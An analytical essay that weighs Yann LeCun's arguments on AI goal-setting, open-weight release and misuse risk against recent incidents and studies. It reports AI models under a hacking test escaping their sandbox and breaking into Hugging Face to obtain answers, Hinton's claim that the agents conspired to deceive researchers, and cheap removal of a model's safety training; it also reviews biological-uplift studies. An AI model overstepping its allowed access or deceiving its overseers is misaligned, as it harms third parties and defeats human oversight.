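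A good answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a model will act when it is working on a task alone. Thorstad's argument is still a reasonable case for optimism, but LeCun can't easily use it. Thorstad grants that goals can go badly wrong when engineers have to write them as formal instructions, and he is optimistic about language models because they may not need such instructions. LeCun wants to replace language models with a system that runs on explicit objectives. The rules would be harder to evade in his design, but any mistakes in them would do more harm.

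LeCun told Levy in 2023 that no demonstration of objective-driven AI existed. A partial one came in 2025, when Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video, and used it to control a robot arm. To pick up and move objects, the system searched for actions whose predicted result came closest to a picture of the goal. The experiment demonstrated planning toward a task objective, but it didn't test guardrails against a system with any reason to get round them. In Seoul, LeCun was still saying that robots will in future need a completely new kind of AI, able to do things nobody has trained it to do.

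### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and many other journalists described the models as rogue, a word that suggests disobedience. OpenAI's first account (2026), however, describes models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

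LeCun gave Forlini a similar explanation in an interview for Fortune published on 1 October. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed", and such incidents "totally preventable".

LeCun may well be right about all of this, but it weakens his argument more than it supports it. People did set the goal of passing a test, but they didn't ask the models to break into another company. The models treated a break-in as an acceptable way to pass. This is the danger Muehlhauser and Russell described, and it arose without any wish to dominate. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In 2016 he had thought a disaster unlikely because it would take so many stupid engineering mistakes, but such mistakes are not so unlikely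 if leading labs design their sandboxes horribly.

However, the incident falls well short of a takeover. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left its usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. In Thorstad's terms, the models pursued access that was useful for their goal, but nothing suggests that they would have disempowered humanity to get it. LeCun expects AI to become safe through early failures like this one, which people survive and can learn from.

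Whether they learned enough is less clear. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of them after it had added safeguards. In the same article, Hinton takes a darker view of the Hugging Face incident than LeCun does, saying that the agents worked together and conspired to deceive the researchers about what they were doing. If so, the description "exactly what they've been asked to do" leaves out an important part of their behaviour.

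Hinton partly agrees with Thorstad about intelligence. If someone told a moderately clever AI to reduce carbon dioxide, it might decide to get rid of people, he said, but a really smart one would realize that the person didn't mean that. He worries that current systems mainly try to achieve the goal they have, and that a much smarter one would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". Even a benevolent AI might do so.

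The companies' own evidence doesn't show that they can reliably set their AI systems' goals. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their makers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

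The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same. The reviewers found that Anthropic hadn't given good enough evidence that the models lack dangerous goals, but they didn't find that the models have such goals.

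Eight days earlier in Seoul, LeCun had similarly said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But aircraft makers have to show that a jet is safe at full power. If a model is safe because it can't do much, a more capable successor will need a new safety case.

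## Whether open release makes AI safer

An AI that follows every instruction is still dangerous if people instruct it to do harm. LeCun argues that developers should release powerful AI openly so that well-meaning people stay ahead of them. He also makes a political argument for open release, which doesn't depend on safety and is the stronger of the two.

### Who should control the assistants

LeCun told TIME that people will ask AI assistants instead of using search engines, and that the assistants will supply their "entire information diet". He thinks the world has too many languages, cultures and values to depend on closed systems for this. He said that no company on the American West Coast could have produced Wikipedia, and that people elsewhere will help train an AI only if the platform is open to them. He added that people need diverse assistants for the same reason they need a diverse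 press.

There are already AI models that a Californian company would have had little reason to build. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose sick cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone.

The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker than the one with the press. Anyone can edit the Wikipedia article that everyone else reads, but someone who alters a released model changes only their own copy, and the company that made the original decides what goes into the next version. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it looked at included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Open weights give people more assistants to choose from but little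 say in how companies make them.

LeCun worried about control by companies, but in 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic on 12 June, and Anthropic could not restore the models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, though the President's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

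This helps LeCun's political argument. Anyone who had built their work on those models lost them for 19 days, whereas people with downloaded weights would have kept their copies. But open release also means that neither the developer nor a government can take back a model that turns out to be dangerous.

LeCun's argument also depends on companies continuing to release good models openly. When he spoke to TIME, Meta's policy was to release its most powerful LLMs openly. Perrigo noted in his newsletter that this had helped Meta's share price, attracted talented researchers and put pressure on its rivals' AI businesses. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, and Meta then kept its new Muse models closed.

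Meta has since partly returned to open release. It published a small open model in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026) and a much larger one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. Meta claims only that Muse Spark Open is the most capable open-weight model from the US (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), so it may have better models that it keeps closed. A diverse press made up of models like these would depend on a few large companies finding it worthwhile to release them.

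### Openness as a safety measure

LeCun told TIME that society can either keep AI "under wraps" and hope that bad people don't get it, or open it as widely as possible so that progress is fast and bad people always trail behind. He firmly favors the second approach.

An open release helps attackers as well as defenders. Both can download the model on the same day, so defenders get ahead only if they can do more with it. They may be able to, since far more people want to protect computers and hospitals than to attack them, and outside experts can study an open model and find its faults. Finding faults this way works well for ordinary open source software because a fix can reach everyone who uses the program. But if researchers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can't repair the copies attackers already have, and attackers won't install an update.

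LeCun's view that governments should regulate products but not research has a similar problem. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research would be "incredibly counterproductive", and accused some leading companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. His distinction is sensible for most uses of AI. A medical device or a car has to be safe whether or not it contains AI, and regulators who know medicine or cars can check that it is.

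Open weights don't fit neatly into either research or products. Publishing them is a normal way to end a research project, but it is also the last chance to check the model before it spreads. A criminal who downloads it will never submit a product for approval. Meta seems to accept that release needs its own check. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. People still disagree about whether a government should require such checks or leave them to the company.

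### What an attacker needs

When Levy raised misuse in WIRED, LeCun said attackers would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) somewhere nobody could detect them. Levy said some countries have all of these. LeCun replied that not even China does, because of an embargo (the American restrictions on chip exports).

The figure of 2,000 GPUs is reasonable for training a model from scratch in 2023. Meta's paper on Llama 2 says that its largest version took about 1.7 million GPU-hours, which would keep 2,000 GPUs busy for five weeks. But someone who downloads a model doesn't have to train it. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model with a single GPU and a budget of less than $200. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the comparison is:

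- **Training the model:** 1.7 million hours × $2 = about $3.4 million
- **Removing its safety training:** less than $200

So the attacker pays less than 1/17,000 of what the developer paid. The alteration stops the model from refusing but doesn't make it more capable, so the danger depends on how capable the released model already was.

Running a model has become easier too. Meta says Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. An intelligence agency that might notice 2,000 GPUs in a warehouse is unlikely to notice a few desktop computers.

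The embargo hasn't kept Chinese models far behind either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match the best closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla put the typical lag at about four months. The lag may be longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

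These comparisons leave out stronger models that companies have not released, so the true gap is probably wider. LeCun may also have been right that China would struggle to match American chips, but a lag of years in chips has not put Chinese models years behind.

Moonshot has at least tried to limit the harm. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% overall when British and American government institutes tested it on hacking in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

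Removing such material probably has only a limited effect, because hacking draws on general programming skill. Moonshot says the new model rivals the top American ones at coding.

### The RAND study

Perrigo asked LeCun why he was sure that attack wouldn't prove more powerful than defence. LeCun called many of the claims about this "complete fantasy" and cited a new report from RAND, an American research organisation. He said RAND had studied whether current AI made it easier to plan a biological attack, and that the answer was "it doesn't", because such systems can't invent anything.

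The report was Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played the part of attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed LLMs from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 on whether the biology and the operation would work, and the researchers combined the two scores:

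viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

| Access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value of 0.64 means that if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

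LeCun's "it doesn't" is too strong a summary. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, the study could have detected only a large effect, and Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to an LLM. They didn't measure how far the LLMs were from being useful, and they warned that the result could change as the technology improved. They also tested only planning, not laboratory work, and Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that even RAND's own public conclusion may have gone too far for that reason.

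LeCun's explanation for the result also omits LLM A's refusals to answer many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet. Lermen and colleagues removed this kind of refusal from a model for less than $200. Refusals don't fully explain the result, though. An extra team skilled at getting around them wrote the highest-scoring plan, and RAND found that the LLM had contributed little to it.

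### The evidence since 2024

Immediately after citing RAND, LeCun told Perrigo that future systems were "a different story". Nearly three years later, some of those future systems exist.

The best experiment so far still gives LeCun some support. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use LLMs and the internet, and the others only the internet. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

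The result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the participants' conversations for RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the LLMs had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with LLMs made the right choices before the practical work began, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Inexperience with lab work was therefore a smaller obstacle than the original results suggested.

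The benefit of LLMs is much clearer for biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The study was fairly small, with 57 participants, and answering questions about biology is easier than doing the work itself.

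Other RAND researchers have reached a conclusion nearly opposite to the one LeCun cited. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, judged that three models from 2024 could guide a motivated person towards developing a biological weapon. One was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released six months after LeCun spoke to TIME. Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' advice without having novices try to follow it, so their evidence is less direct than that from the laboratory trial. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that LLM agents can begin to use specialised biology software, which could reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

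This means that people should no longer cite the RAND study as evidence about current models, and LeCun's own concession is a reason not to. None of this proves that an LLM would let a beginner carry out a biological attack.

Developers of closed models can monitor how people use them, which is a clear advantage. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, which it could not have done if they had been running a downloaded model on their own computers. But this advantage is limited, since 89.6% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite safeguards.

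### "My good AI against your bad AI"

Finally, LeCun told Perrigo that if someone builds a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, "smarter, good AIs" will take it down, as police and armies do with dangerous people. This defence doesn't require attackers to be short of chips or models to be harmless.

Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have in a world of open source AI. LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun, and that the police keep a legal monopoly on force even though many people own extremely powerful weapons. Perrigo asked, "And that's going well?" LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI was.

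LeCun had a point about the monopoly on force. It is a legal monopoly, so the police can keep it even if other people have weapons. But guns are a poor example of defence keeping up with attack. Police mostly arrive after the shooting has started, and a society with many guns survives because each attacker can reach only so many people before someone stops them. That limit doesn't apply to a virus that spreads by itself, or to a program that attacks thousands of hospitals at once. Police also deter crime by identifying criminals, which is harder if the weapon is a file that runs on a private computer.

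LeCun gave a better example in his interview with Lex Fridman. As Koçak and colleagues summarise it, he expects a personal AI assistant to work like a spam filter, blocking an AI that tries to manipulate its user. This defence has a real chance of working because the assistant sees every message first and is at least as clever as the attacker. He also argued that breakthroughs spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive advantage. This suggests that no AI company will dominate the others, but it fits badly with his argument in TIME, which depends on the good side keeping its lead.

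For the good AI to win, defenders must have the better model and put it to use in time, at a cost they can afford, and people must be able to recover from any attack that gets through. Computer security comes closest to meeting these conditions, since a company can use AI to search its own software for faults and send out a repair within days. Biology is much further from meeting them. According to the RAND report that LeCun cited, a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while developing a vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion. A defender with a much better AI could still lose because of that 10,000-to-one difference in cost. But RAND counted only 36 biological attacks among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks in 50 years, with a median death toll of zero, so such attacks have been much harder to carry out than the costs suggest.

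Defenders currently have some lead, largely because the best models are closed. By Raschka's measure, companies with access to these models have about three months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar ability. If all developers published their weights on the first day, as LeCun's argument implies they should, defenders would lose that lead. Three months is long enough to repair a web browser, but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers, and certainly not to develop and distribute a vaccine.
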